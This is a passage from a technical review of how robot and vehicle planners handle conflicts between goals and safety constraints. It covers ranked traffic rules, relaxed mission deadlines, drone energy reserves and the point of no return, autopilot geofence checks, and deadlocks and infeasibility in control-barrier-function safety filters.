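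Rounding also removes real differences. If two plans' violations of a rule round to the same level, lower-ranked rules decide between the plans, and the planner may choose the one that violates the higher-ranked rule more. In traffic tests, Halder and colleagues gave ten of the twelve rules 31 violation levels each but gave collisions only one, so the planner scored a light touch and a full-speed crash the same on that rule. They note that other settings are possible, and a builder should use one that distinguishes collisions by severity.

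#### Measuring size and duration together

The standard robustness of "always stay in lane" depends only on the worst moment. Two plans that go 1.2 metres over the line get the same score even if one returns to the lane and the other never does. Measures based only on time don't reflect how far over the line the car goes.

Halder and colleagues combine the two in a measure called space-left-time robustness. At each moment of a violation, the program looks ahead through the rest of it and finds the largest value of

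size of the violation at a later moment + w × (time until that moment ÷ planning horizon).

They used a weight w of 15 and a horizon of 3 seconds. A car that stays 1.2 metres over the line for one more second scores 1.2 + 15 × 1/3 = 6.2, and one that stays there for all 3 seconds scores 16.2. At this weight, each second over the line adds as much to the score as 5 metres of sideways distance. A smaller weight would favour shallower violations that last longer.

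In a simulated intersection, the car had to make way for an ambulance. With a measure based only on time, it drove off the road and did not return to its lane. With the combined measure, it moved aside and came back.

#### How well it worked

Across 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan. The usual method optimises one rule at a time and holds each result fixed while it works on the next. Halder and colleagues built a version of it for comparison, which took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3% of scenarios. When it succeeded, its plans were about as good as the planner's. The high failure rate may be partly due to their implementation, which discarded every random sample that didn't match the earlier results.

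They also compared their search with five others that tried about the same number of samples. Theirs scored at least as well in 74 to 93% of scenarios, depending on the competitor.

The planner is still too slow to drive a car at the replanning rate used in the simulation. The simulated car replanned every 0.2 seconds, but computing each plan took nearly 0.4 seconds on a workstation processor. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a real vehicle.

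The ranking of the rules also differs between the two sets of experiments. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, making progress ranks above lane keeping, so the car passes. In the traffic tests, lane keeping is sixth of the twelve rules and keeping to the schedule is last. A car that strictly followed the second ranking would stay behind the broken-down vehicle, so a builder who copies the twelve rules should check this case first.

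### Relaxing deadlines and subtasks

A mission written in temporal logic can specify the order of its subtasks and a deadline for each. When the whole mission is infeasible, the robot may still be able to finish late, skip a subtask or substitute a similar one. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) combines these options in one planner. The planner takes a map, a mission and a list of permitted changes, each with a penalty. It builds a graph that tracks the robot's position, its progress through the mission and any change it is partway through. The shortest path through this graph is the acceptable plan with the lowest total penalty.

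In one example, a car has to reach site T2 and stay there for 2 time units, finishing by time 6. It can't finish before time 9, so the planner extends the deadline by 3. In another, an obstacle blocks site T1, and the user allows T2, T3, T4 or T5 as substitutes, with penalties of 5, 8, 11 and 14. The planner chooses T2, which gives a total penalty of 11, including 6 for driving.

The planner may also have to trade delay against substitution. When the car had to spend 3 time units at T1 within the first 5, the planner found three efficient plans. The car could go to T5 instead and be on time, follow a compromise plan that was 3 units late, or visit T1 itself and finish 7 units late. A weight between 0 and 1 determines which plan the planner returns, but with only three plans, an operator could choose one directly.

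Some changes make sense only for a whole group of steps. Suppose a car must stay at T1 for 2 time units, but the only open part of T1 is a no-parking zone. A planner that substitutes one time unit at a time drives through T1, counts that as the first unit and spends the second at T2, so it completes neither visit. Kamale and colleagues let the user specify that 2 units at T2 replace 2 units at T1. Similarly, a user could allow the inspection drone to photograph D from further away. Apart from deadlines, their planner changes only what the user has listed, so it won't relax a no-go zone unless the user lists it.

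### What ScenicRules tests

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, February 2026) is a driving benchmark based on a rulebook of 19 rules in seven groups, including collision avoidance, road compliance, progress and passenger comfort. Users can reorder whole groups, which is much easier than choosing among the more than 10^35 possible orders of the individual rules.

The benchmark has 200 common traffic situations and 27 near-accidents based on California collision reports. Each is a short program that generates variations, and a search algorithm looks for those in which the car breaks rules. Chang and colleagues tested two basic planners in simulation, one that follows a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 variations of each situation. The severity score runs from 0 to 1 and gives higher-ranked rules more weight, but does not reflect how badly the car broke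 each rule.

| Situations | Path follower: runs with a violation | Path follower: average severity | Learned planner: runs with a violation | Learned planner: average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

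The path follower did better in common situations and worse in near-accidents, probably because sticking to a given path leaves little room to avoid anything. The percentages don't show how often either planner would break a rule in normal traffic, because the search was designed to find violations and even breaking a comfort rule counted as one.

The benchmark also can't separate necessary violations from avoidable ones. When rules conflict, even a perfect planner has to break one, and Chang and colleagues don't report the least violation possible in each situation. The pass/fail test by Xiao and colleagues would provide that comparison. Neither planner was built to follow a ranking, so the results are weak evidence about planners that are.

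Chang and colleagues also compared their rulebook's choices between pairs of trajectories with people's preferences in 92 scenarios. Its choice matched the majority preference on 80.9% of pairs. A random forest (a standard learned classifier) trained on such preferences did about as well, at 82.3%. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

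Choosing a separate rule order for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. Each order appears to have been chosen using the same preferences it was scored against, in which case agreement could only rise. One change is still informative. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the default order made it swerve to keep its distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

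The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed on 69 pairs.

### Which constraints may be ranked, and who sets the order

The five planning methods differ on what a planner may never break:

| Source | Absolute | May be broken or changed |
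|---|---|---|
| Reyes Castro and colleagues | Reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles | Road rules, including staying off the sidewalk |
| Censi and colleagues | Nothing | Every rule, including avoiding collisions |
| Xiao and colleagues | Physical limits such as maximum braking | Every rule, including clearance from pedestrians |
| Kamale and colleagues | Everything the user has not made changeable | Deadlines and listed subtasks |
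| Halder and colleagues | Limits on acceleration and steering speed | All twelve rules, including avoiding collisions |

Making the goal absolute is the most dangerous of these choices. The 2013 planner would drive along the sidewalk if that were the only route left, because it cannot abandon the goal. When the goal is a delivery or a photograph, it should rank below every safety constraint.

Censi and colleagues make no rule absolute because sometimes every outcome is bad and the car still has to choose one. Under a strict ranking, a planner breaks the top rule only if every available option breaks it, so the rule works like an absolute constraint as long as an acceptable plan exists. For the drone that waited at A and still flew on to B, every way home uses some of the reserve. A planner that treats the reserve as an absolute constraint returns no plan, while one that treats it as the top-ranked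 rule sends the drone straight home, which uses the least of the reserve.

This suggests treating safety constraints as absolute when deciding whether to start or continue a mission, and ranking them only for emergencies in which even stopping would break one. Ordinary road rules, such as not crossing the lane line, can be ranked from the start. Halder and colleagues add that an operator or a checking program should approve any planned violation. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

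Researchers also disagree about who should set the order. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. They would leave the rest to manufacturers. Chang and colleagues let users reorder the groups freely, since an ambulance on duty may need to put progress above road rules and a car with weak brakes needs more distance. They also provide a program that learns the order from people's preferences.

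Preferences can show that a ranking of rules seems reasonable, but not that it is lawful or fair to people outside the car. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as ranking passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. The passengers might well approve, but an oncoming driver would bear much of the risk.

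## Replanning after the mission has started

A mission that was feasible at take-off can become infeasible in flight, as when the drone used up its spare energy holding at A. The wind may also rise, an obstacle may move onto the route, or an authority may close another zone. The system therefore has to check before each step that the step breaks no safety constraint and leaves a safe ending reachable.

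### The point of no return

Suppose the inspection drone has set out to photograph A and B. At A it has 80 units of energy left. Flying to B and then home uses 35 + 20 = 55 units, so it would land with 25, which is 5 more than the reserve.

Now the wind rises and multiplies the energy cost of every leg by m. (Real wind costs more in some directions than others, but one multiplier keeps the arithmetic simple.) The drone can go on to B only if

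80 − 55m ≥ 20,

which means m can be at most 60/55, or about 1.09. At m = 1.2, the possible checks at A give these results:

| Plan checked at A | Energy left at the end | Keeps the reserve of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to B | 80 − 42 = 38 | Yes |
| Fly to B, then home | 80 − 66 = 14 | No |
| Fly home now | 80 − 24 = 56 | Yes |

A program that checks only the next leg would send the drone to B. The general test is E − m(n + h) ≥ R, where E is the energy left, n is the energy the next leg normally uses, h is the least energy normally needed to get home safely from the end of that leg, m is the multiplier on normal energy use, and R is the reserve.

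The point of no return is the last place on the route from which the drone can still get home with its reserve. It may lie partway along a leg. If the map is flat and energy use is proportional to distance, the leg from A to B passes within 10 units of base, and at m = 1.2 the drone could fly about 92% of it before reaching the point of no return. The drone could therefore leave A and still get home with its reserve, but it would have to turn back before reaching B, so the trip is pointless unless the wind drops.

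The drone has to estimate m, for example by comparing the energy it has used with the energy its model predicted. Suppose the estimate is 1.05 but could be wrong by 0.05 either way. At 1.05 the drone would land with about 22 units, but at 1.10 it would land with 19.5. The test should use the upper end of the range, so the drone should go home.

### Repairing the plan or starting again

When the test fails, the system should first make sure it has a safe fallback, such as the direct flight home from A. It can then look for a better plan.

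Repairing the old plan means changing only the part that no longer works, for example by adding a detour round a new obstacle. This is usually faster than planning from scratch, and the new route is more predictable for operators and other aircraft. But a repair that keeps an infeasible goal can't succeed. At m = 1.2, even the shortest route to B is infeasible for the drone, so the planner has to drop B as a goal.

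A repair can also lose part of the mission without anyone deciding to drop it. *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes two ways to resume a paused mission. Normally, if the drone was taking pictures when it paused, it flies back to the last waypoint and repeats the leg so the survey has no gap. An optional feature in version 2.0 rejoins the route without going back, which leaves the rest of the interrupted leg unphotographed. PX4 recommends keeping this option off for camera surveys. But repeating the leg uses extra energy, so the system has to run the test for a safe ending before it resumes.

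Planning takes time, and a drone uses energy while it waits. If hovering uses 1 unit a minute, the drone at A has 5 minutes to plan in calm air before it can no longer reach B. The planner therefore needs a deadline, after which the drone follows the fallback.

The system has to check often enough that it can't pass the point of no return between checks. The interval must also leave time to compute a new plan and start following it. Far from that point, a check every minute may be enough, with extra checks whenever the map changes or the drone leaves its course.

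Frequent checks can make a drone switch back and forth between plans. If the estimate of m varies between 1.08 and 1.10, the predicted energy on landing varies between 20.6 and 19.5, and a drone that reacted to every estimate would keep turning round. Two thresholds prevent this. The drone turns for home as soon as the prediction falls below 20, but goes back towards B only if it rises above, say, 23. Setting the second threshold too high would at worst mean a missed photograph, whereas lowering the first would put the reserve at risk. A simpler rule is never to resume the mission after turning for home.

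### Replanning for the safety constraints alone

A full plan can take too long to compute in flight. In *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a simulated drone brings a tool to a worker on a power line. Planning the original 17-second flight, with all its comfort and timing requirements, took about 11 minutes.

During the flight, the system checks the drone every 0.5 seconds. It replans if the drone is more than 1 metre off course or too close to breaking a safety constraint. The new plan has to satisfy only three rules: stay inside the workspace, avoid obstacles and don't approach the worker from behind. It runs only as far as an upcoming waypoint on the old trajectory, where the original requirements apply again. In 50 simulated disturbances, replanning took a median of 0.745 seconds and at most 2.65 seconds. The shorter plan and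 the smaller set of rules both save time, but the tests did not measure how much each one saves.

These times are short, but they exceed the 0.4 seconds that the settings reserve for computing a new plan. In the median case, the plan would be ready after the drone should have started following it. Waypoints are 1 second apart, so in the slowest case the scheduled time for the next waypoint would already have passed. A builder should base the planning allowance on the slowest measured time and make sure the drone can hover safely for that long. Replanning runs on a ground station, so a drone that loses its radio link needs another fallback on board.

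The three rules don't include an energy reserve. If a gust pushed the inspection drone off course between A and B at m = 1.2, this method would steer it back towards B, and it would land with less than 14 units of energy. When energy limits a mission, the rules for the new plan should include the reserve, and the system should check that it can still end the mission safely before it rejoins the old route.

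### When an assumption about the environment fails

A robot can sometimes recover when an assumption in its specification fails. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle. The specification assumes that an obstacle in the neighbouring walkway will stay there. If the obstacle moves into the aisle before the robot sets off, the robot has to find another way.

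An earlier method asked the user to add an assumption that the obstacle would eventually leave, so the robot could wait. Meng and Kress-Gazit's program recovers without the user:

1. *Detect.* A monitor compares each change in the environment with the assumptions and interrupts the robot's action if one fails.
2. *Relax.* The program rewrites the failed assumption to allow the change it has just observed. It doesn't relax the robot's safety constraints.
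3. *Rebuild.* It tries to build a new controller that starts from the current situation and pursues the interrupted goal first.
4. *Propose a skill.* If no controller exists, it randomly changes the start and end conditions of existing skills until it finds new ones that would make the task possible. A motion planner then tries to turn them into real movements. If that fails, the program rules out the proposal and continues searching.

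In the example, the new skill is driving through the walkway, which is now empty.

They tested the program on a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to carry a cup between two tables. Three assumptions failed during one run:

| What changed | Relaxing the assumption | Finding new skills | Building a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the spot where the robot was going to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
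| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time, but a single run can't establish a success rate. The search time also depends on chance. Another run for the empty cup took 38 seconds, though it found a solution with one new skill instead of two. A wheeled robot can usually stand still for that long, but a drone has to account for the energy it uses while hovering.

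The relaxed assumption allows only the exact change that the monitor saw. Someone who moves the cone once may well move it again, and the new controller is not guaranteed to work if they do. A builder could relax the assumption to let the cone move anywhere, but then there might be no controller that always completes the task.

The program can't recover if the robot is already breaking a safety constraint. If the obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is there, they are in the same region, which the specification forbids, and no new skill can undo the violation. The robot then needs an emergency rule, such as moving away by the route that does the least harm. New skills also don't help if the robot's motors or position estimates are too unreliable to carry them out.

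#### Proposals from a language model

Random search becomes too slow when the environment has many objects and regions. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose the new skills. The program describes the environment, the controller's behavior and the failed assumption to the model in ordinary language. A formal check then determines whether the proposed skills make the specification achievable. If they don't, the program tells the model which safety constraint they break or which goal remains out of reach, and the model tries again, up to five times.

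In three runs on each of 12 failures across four simulated settings, the program found skills that passed the check in 35 of 36 runs (97%). Without the feedback it succeeded in 72% of runs, and without the descriptions in ordinary language it succeeded in 56%. In the smallest setting, the program took 92 seconds on average, compared with 144 for random search. In the nine larger cases, random search found nothing within 3,000 seconds. When left running on one of them, it ran out of memory after more than five hours.

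The speed comparison is biased towards the language model, which ran on heavily optimised graphics processors while the random search ran on an ordinary processor. It also omits the one-time preparation of the descriptions, which took about 80 seconds in the smallest setting. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The tests used OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, and current models would probably need fewer attempts.

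The check confirms only that the task is achievable if each new skill works as described. A success in these tests meant passing that check, and no robot had to carry out the skills. A motion planner is still needed to find a real movement, as in the 2024 program.

### Moving objects instead of changing the goal

A robot that can move objects may be able to clear the obstacles that boundary tracing lists. *Making Infeasible Tasks Feasible* deals with the opposite problem, where the robot has to put something into a gap.

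In its simplest example, a robot that can climb about 1 unit has to reach a platform 3 units high. A lower platform stands beside it and a movable block sits on the ground, each 1 unit high. The robot carries the block onto the lower platform, climbs onto the block and steps up to the goal. Harder tasks have fewer blocks than gaps, so the robot has to use one block as a step to fetch another, then pick up the first and use it elsewhere.

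The planner works at two levels. A simple search first proposes which blocks to move and roughly where, without checking the exact geometry. A sampling planner then looks for precise positions and movements. It mostly follows the proposal but sometimes tries other moves. If a proposed move keeps failing, the planner removes it and the search generates a new proposal.

The researchers compared this with proposals from a language model, GPT 5.1, and with sampling that had no proposal to follow. The table gives the range of average planning times across nine environments for each length of task:

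| Source of the proposal | Tasks needing two moves | Tasks needing six moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 7.1–8.2 s | 7.5–8.3 s |
| Language model | 16–38 s | 107–272 s |
| None | 8–110 s | No plan within 10,000 iterations |

The language model was slower mainly because each reply took a long time, although it also proposed a wrong move in two of the nine longer tasks. These results apply when the list of usable blocks is correct. When the researchers added blocks that would not fit, planning with the simple search took 18 to 57 seconds. In one such task, the planner took 57 seconds if it had to keep a faulty proposal and 12 seconds if it could request a new one.

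They also demonstrated the method with two real robots. A four-legged robot had to cross tables whose heights differed by about 20 centimetres, but it could climb only 15. A humanoid robot placed two 12-centimetre blocks as steps, and the four-legged robot reached its goal. The planner took 8.1 seconds. Cameras around the room tracked the robots. The method assumes that every object's position is known and that each block stays where the humanoid puts it.

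The planner's task ends when the robot reaches the goal, so the planner doesn't check whether the robot can get back. A robot that picks up the block it climbed on may strand itself. If the robot has to return, for example to recharge, the planner should check that a safe ending is still possible before the robot moves each block. The builder also has to specify which objects the robot may move, since a box useful as a step may be propping open a fire door. Moving objects wouldn't help the inspection drone with site C, because the closed zone is a legal boundary.

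### What drone autopilots check

Drone autopilots already make some of these checks. PX4 checks a mission when the operator uploads it and again before starting it. If any item in the mission conflicts with a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must stay inside or outside, PX4 notifies the operator and does not start the mission. A drone already in the air holds its position. PX4 would reject the four-site mission because of C if someone had entered the closed zone as a geofence.

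With C removed, the mission to A, B and D might well pass. PX4 can also require wind and flight time to be within set limits, but none of the mission checks it lists adds up the energy needed for the whole route, so the planner or the operator has to do that. They should also check the legs between waypoints. PX4 flies straight from one waypoint to the next, and its documentation describes the geofence check in terms of mission items, so a builder should not assume that it detects a leg that crosses a closed zone between two permitted points. Automatic checks can also miss obstacles that aren't on the map. The manual for a commercial drone from Sentera warns that the checks after upload don't account for power lines or buildings.

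During flight, the geofence applies in every mode, including manual. According to PX4's *Geofence*, the operator chooses what the drone does if it crosses the boundary. It may only issue a warning, but more commonly it returns to a safe place. PX4 also rejects a new geofence that excludes the home position or that the drone would already be violating. These two rules prevent some impossible situations, but a new zone could satisfy both and still block the only route home that the drone has enough energy to fly.

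The test for a safe ending has to use the route that the autopilot will actually fly. A straight line home may cross a closed zone or hit an obstacle, and autopilots offer several alternatives:

- ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode*, from another open-source autopilot, describes a return that retraces the path the vehicle has already travelled.
- ArduPilot's *Using DO_RETURN_PATH_START Mission Command* explains how to mark part of the mission as a safe return path, which the vehicle joins at the closest point.
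- PX4 can fly directly home, fly directly to the mission's landing approach, or follow the mission route to its landing point.

These routes can use very different amounts of energy. In calm air, the inspection drone reaches B with 45 units left and needs 20 to fly straight home. Retracing its path through A would take 55, so it would run out on the way. If a closed zone between B and the base forced a detour that brought the trip home to 30 units, the drone would land with 15, and it should not have gone on to B.

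The software needs the whole remaining route to calculate what it would take to finish or rejoin a mission. PX4 normally keeps only a few mission items in working memory. *Mission Route Cache* describes an optional store that holds the complete route and all the safe landing points. Other features can use the route only after every item has loaded, so they don't plan with an incomplete route.

Extra landing zones move the point of no return further out. DroneUp's *ADR 0136 containment*, a design document from a drone delivery company, provides for zones chosen in advance where a drone in difficulty may land instead of returning home. At m = 1.2, the inspection drone reaches B with 38 units left. With an approved landing zone 10 units away, it could land with 26 left. The operator would have to decide before the flight whether a photograph of B is worth having to collect the drone from that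 zone.

A geofence inside the autopilot can fail together with the autopilot. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, pointed out that geofences at the time relied on the same hardware and software as the rest of the flight control, and proposed a separate system that could take over guidance to keep the drone within bounds. The same argument applies to the test of whether the drone can still end its mission safely. If the navigation software has the wrong position, it will miscalculate both the route home and the energy needed to get there.

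## Conflicts inside the controller: no allowed command, or no progress

A planner approves a route based on the information available at the time. A controller then turns the route into steering, braking and motor commands, often a hundred or more times a second. A conflict between the goal and a safety constraint can arise at any of those steps. For example, a cyclist may swerve, or the brakes may be weaker than modelled. The planner is usually too slow to help. A car at 10 m/s travels nearly 4 metres while the ranked-rule planner of Halder and colleagues computes one plan.

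The controller can fail because no available command satisfies every safety constraint, or because it satisfies them all by keeping the system still forever.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes or blocks any that would break a safety constraint. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that one filter can supervise a planner, a learned policy or a human operator without modifying them.

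The most common kind uses a control barrier function, in the form developed by Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The robot moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the allowed commands u,

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

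- x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes.
- u is the command that the filter sends to the motors, and u_nom is the command that the controller asked for.
- f(x) is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is the effect of the command.
- h(x) is the barrier function. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.
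- ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, so the left side of the inequality is the rate at which h changes.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast h may fall.

Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α(h) = 0.5h. The robot may approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away, and it may not approach at all once it touches the obstacle. Some earlier methods never allowed h to fall, which would stop a robot from approaching any obstacle.

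If every safe state has an allowed command that satisfies the inequality, and the resulting controller is smooth enough, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Kim (2026) warns in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that researchers often claim this guarantee without checking the condition, and calls an unchecked h a "candidate". If the optimisation has no solution at some state, the controller is undefined there and the guarantee no longer applies.

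### When no allowed command is safe

A vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 8 metres away, and it can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

A filter that uses the distance d to the wall as h classifies this state as safe because d is positive. Braking changes the speed immediately but the distance only later, so engineers use an extension that applies the inequality twice. With α(h) = κh, the extended inequality requires braking of at least 2κv − κ²d, where v is the speed. For κ = 1 this gives 20 − 8 = 12 m/s², far more than the brakes can deliver, so the optimisation has no solution.

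An engineer might loosen the constraint by raising κ to 4. The required braking becomes 80 − 128 = −48 m/s², so the optimisation has a solution again and the vehicle continues at full speed. The filter first requires braking when the wall is 5 metres away, and almost immediately it requires more than the brakes can deliver. If the vehicle then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s instead of 4.5 m/s.

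*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, September 2026) distinguishes two causes of infeasibility. Infeasibility is *intrinsic* if the safe set contains states from which the robot can't avoid leaving it, as here. It is *representational* if the robot can always stay in the set but the chosen h or α leaves no allowed command in some states. In the paper's simulation of a similar vehicle, retuning restored a solution only briefly.

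One of their examples shows how the representation can fail. A quantity x has to stay between −1 and 1. It drifts outwards from the middle, but the drift fades near the edges, where the controller can always push x back. This range is therefore a safe set, and h = 1 − x² describes it correctly. With one choice of constants, h falls by at least 0.25 per second where h = 0.5, whatever the command. Setting α(h) = h/4 permits a fall of only 0.125 per second, so the optimisation fails there. Setting α(h) = h/2 permits exactly 0.25 and works everywhere. Loosening the constraint is the right repair here because x was never going to leave the set.

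Lin and colleagues recommend testing the safe set first. If the robot has an allowed command that keeps it inside the set at every point on the boundary, the engineer can adjust h or α. Otherwise, the engineer has to shrink the set or strengthen the actuators. For the vehicle, the smaller set uses h = d − v²/(2 × 5), the distance left over after a full stop. This resembles the drone's energy margin for getting home. At 8 metres from the wall, the smaller set limits the speed to 8.9 m/s. The vehicle has h = −2, so it left that set before the optimisation failed. Alternatively, brakes a quarter stronger, at 6.25 m/s², would have stopped it in 8 metres.

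This test requires one formula for a vehicle and a wall, but Lin and colleagues note that in general it may be as hard as proving that h is valid.

### Finding which constraints conflict

A robot working among others has many safety constraints, which may conflict even if it could satisfy each one alone. When they do, the optimisation returns only a failure. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) computes a "feasibility reserve" that shows the size and cause of the failure. Its program searches for a weighting of the constraints under which their combined demand exceeds what all the actuators can supply. If the reserve is negative, no allowed command exists, and the constraints with non-zero weights are the ones in conflict. Relaxing an interaction that the program had identified restored feasibility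 in 94% of 52 infeasible situations.

They also used the reserve to decide how much each robot should do to avoid the others. In 320 paired simulations, this reduced the share of control steps with no solution from about 50% to 6.2%. The number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160, which is still 15%.

The reserve applies to a single moment and depends on the chosen barrier function. For the vehicle near the wall, it is 5 − 12 = −7 with κ = 1, but 5 + 48 = 53 with κ = 4. An engineer who saw only the value for κ = 4 would think the vehicle had plenty of room.

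### When the robot is safe but stuck

A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at the origin. A robot stands at (−1, 0), touching the obstacle, and its goal is at (3, 0) on the far side. The robot has no inertia, so the command is its velocity. The controller's desired velocity is the vector from the robot to the goal, (4, 0).

At (−1, 0), h = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero and its gradient is (−2, 0). The inequality becomes −2u₁ ≥ 0, so the robot may move left, up or down but not right. The permitted command closest to (4, 0) is (0, 0). A sideways command such as (0, 4) is also safe, but its squared distance from (4, 0) is 32, compared with 16 for stopping. The filter therefore stops the robot, and it does the same at every later step because nothing has changed.

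Control engineers call this a deadlock, even though the robot still has permitted moves. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the exact condition in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. For a robot like this one, which can move in any direction, a deadlock occurs on the boundary of the safe set wherever the requested motion points straight into the obstacle. The location doesn't depend on which valid h or α the engineer chooses, so retuning α can't remove the deadlock.

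This deadlock is unstable. If the robot starts one degree further round the circle, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the obstacle, and the robot slides round to the top in about 1.6 seconds. Sensor noise would probably free a real robot. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026), a single unstable point like this is the best an engineer can expect when the safe set has a hole that the robot must go round.

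Other obstacles create stable deadlocks, to which the robot returns after a small push. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that on a flat map, a deadlock in a corner where two boundaries cross is always stable. In simulation, Chen and colleagues removed some stable deadlocks by tuning the controller and the filter together. But Mestres and colleagues found an obstacle with an inward curve that creates stable deadlocks whatever stabilising controller the engineer uses.

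A robot with a safety filter can also circle forever or wander ever further from its goal. A monitor that only checks whether the robot has stopped would miss both.

Demonstrations of safety filters often use robots without inertia. Kim points out that such a robot can always stop instantly among fixed obstacles, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of how a filter would perform on a vehicle that needs room to brake. The robot at the circle always had a safe command available but still failed to reach its goal.

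### Keeping the optimisation solvable

A common remedy is a slack variable δ, which lets the optimisation break a constraint by δ in return for a penalty such as pδ². The effect depends on which constraint gets the slack. Ames and colleagues relax the goal, so a car with cruise control drops below its set speed to keep its distance from a slower car in front. Reis and colleagues note that a robot controlled this way may fail to reach its goal.

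Adding slack to a safety constraint turns it into a preference, as in minimum-violation planning. A larger penalty on the slack doesn't always help. With κ = 1, the vehicle near the wall needs 12 m/s² of braking but has only 5, so the slack is at least 7 whatever the penalty. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, prove a general version of this for robots with limited braking. They calculate the largest slack the controller could use and enlarge the safety margin to compensate, so the real limit still holds. The robots then need more space. In the paper's simulations, robots with a radius of 1 metre used a margin of 4 metres on top of their stopping distance.

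Another remedy is to keep the robot away from states that have no safe command. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, explain that a controller that optimises one step at a time can choose a command that is best now but leaves no safe command for the next step. They add a "feasibility constraint" that rules out such commands and never conflicts with the existing constraints. In their example, this constraint keeps a car from approaching the car in front too fast to brake in time.

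The added constraint depends on an accurate braking limit. If a wet road reduces braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10. Assuming weaker brakes is safer but makes the vehicle slower, and Kim describes robots so conservative that they don't move near obstacles. A planner can also use the barrier inequality to reject states before the controller reaches them. If the inequality is too strict, the planner may report that no route exists when one does, so that report doesn't prove the goal is infeasible.

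### Preventing and breaking deadlocks

Robots that meet at a crossing can deadlock because each waits for the other. Rostomyan and colleagues prevent this by making the robots yield unequally. Their controller uses a "yielding matrix", whose entries set how strongly each robot gives way to each of the others. They prove that the robots can't deadlock if one has priority over all the others and every stopped robot's own controller commands it to move forward.

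In a simulation with two robots, the one with priority broke down 10 metres before the centre of the crossing, and the other went first. When it broke down inside the crossing, the other robot stopped safely at the edge but could not continue until someone cleared the crossing. The proof assumes that every robot follows its commands.

*OpenRing* (2026) describes a guard that prevents deadlocks on warehouse floors with one-way lanes. The guard rejects any route proposed by the planner that could let a ring of vehicles block one another. It guarantees that deadlocks won't occur with any planner, even one that proposes the worst possible routes, though bad routes still reduce the number of deliveries. Because the planner may stop responding at any time, the guard also rejects states that only a later change of route could repair.

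Other designs wait for a deadlock and then break it:

- *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) declares a deadlock if, among other signs, a robot hasn't advanced to its next waypoint within a set time. A path planner then coordinates the robots nearby, after which they return to their usual controller.
- *FORMULA* (2026), a controller for robots moving in formation, declares a deadlock when safety penalties dominate and a robot has almost stopped. It changes the reference position that the robot is trying to reach, and leaves the safety constraints in place.

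Detection takes time, and a short time limit will cause false alarms when a robot is only waiting for someone to pass. The first of these designs therefore sets a minimum interval between alarms.

### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers also use run-time assurance, in which a separate component monitors the main controller and intervenes before it breaks a constraint. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) describes two ways to intervene. Filtering changes the command as little as possible and can handle many constraints at once. Switching replaces the main controller with a backup. It usually covers only one or a few constraints and tends to intervene earlier than necessary, but it doesn't need to solve an optimisation that might fail.

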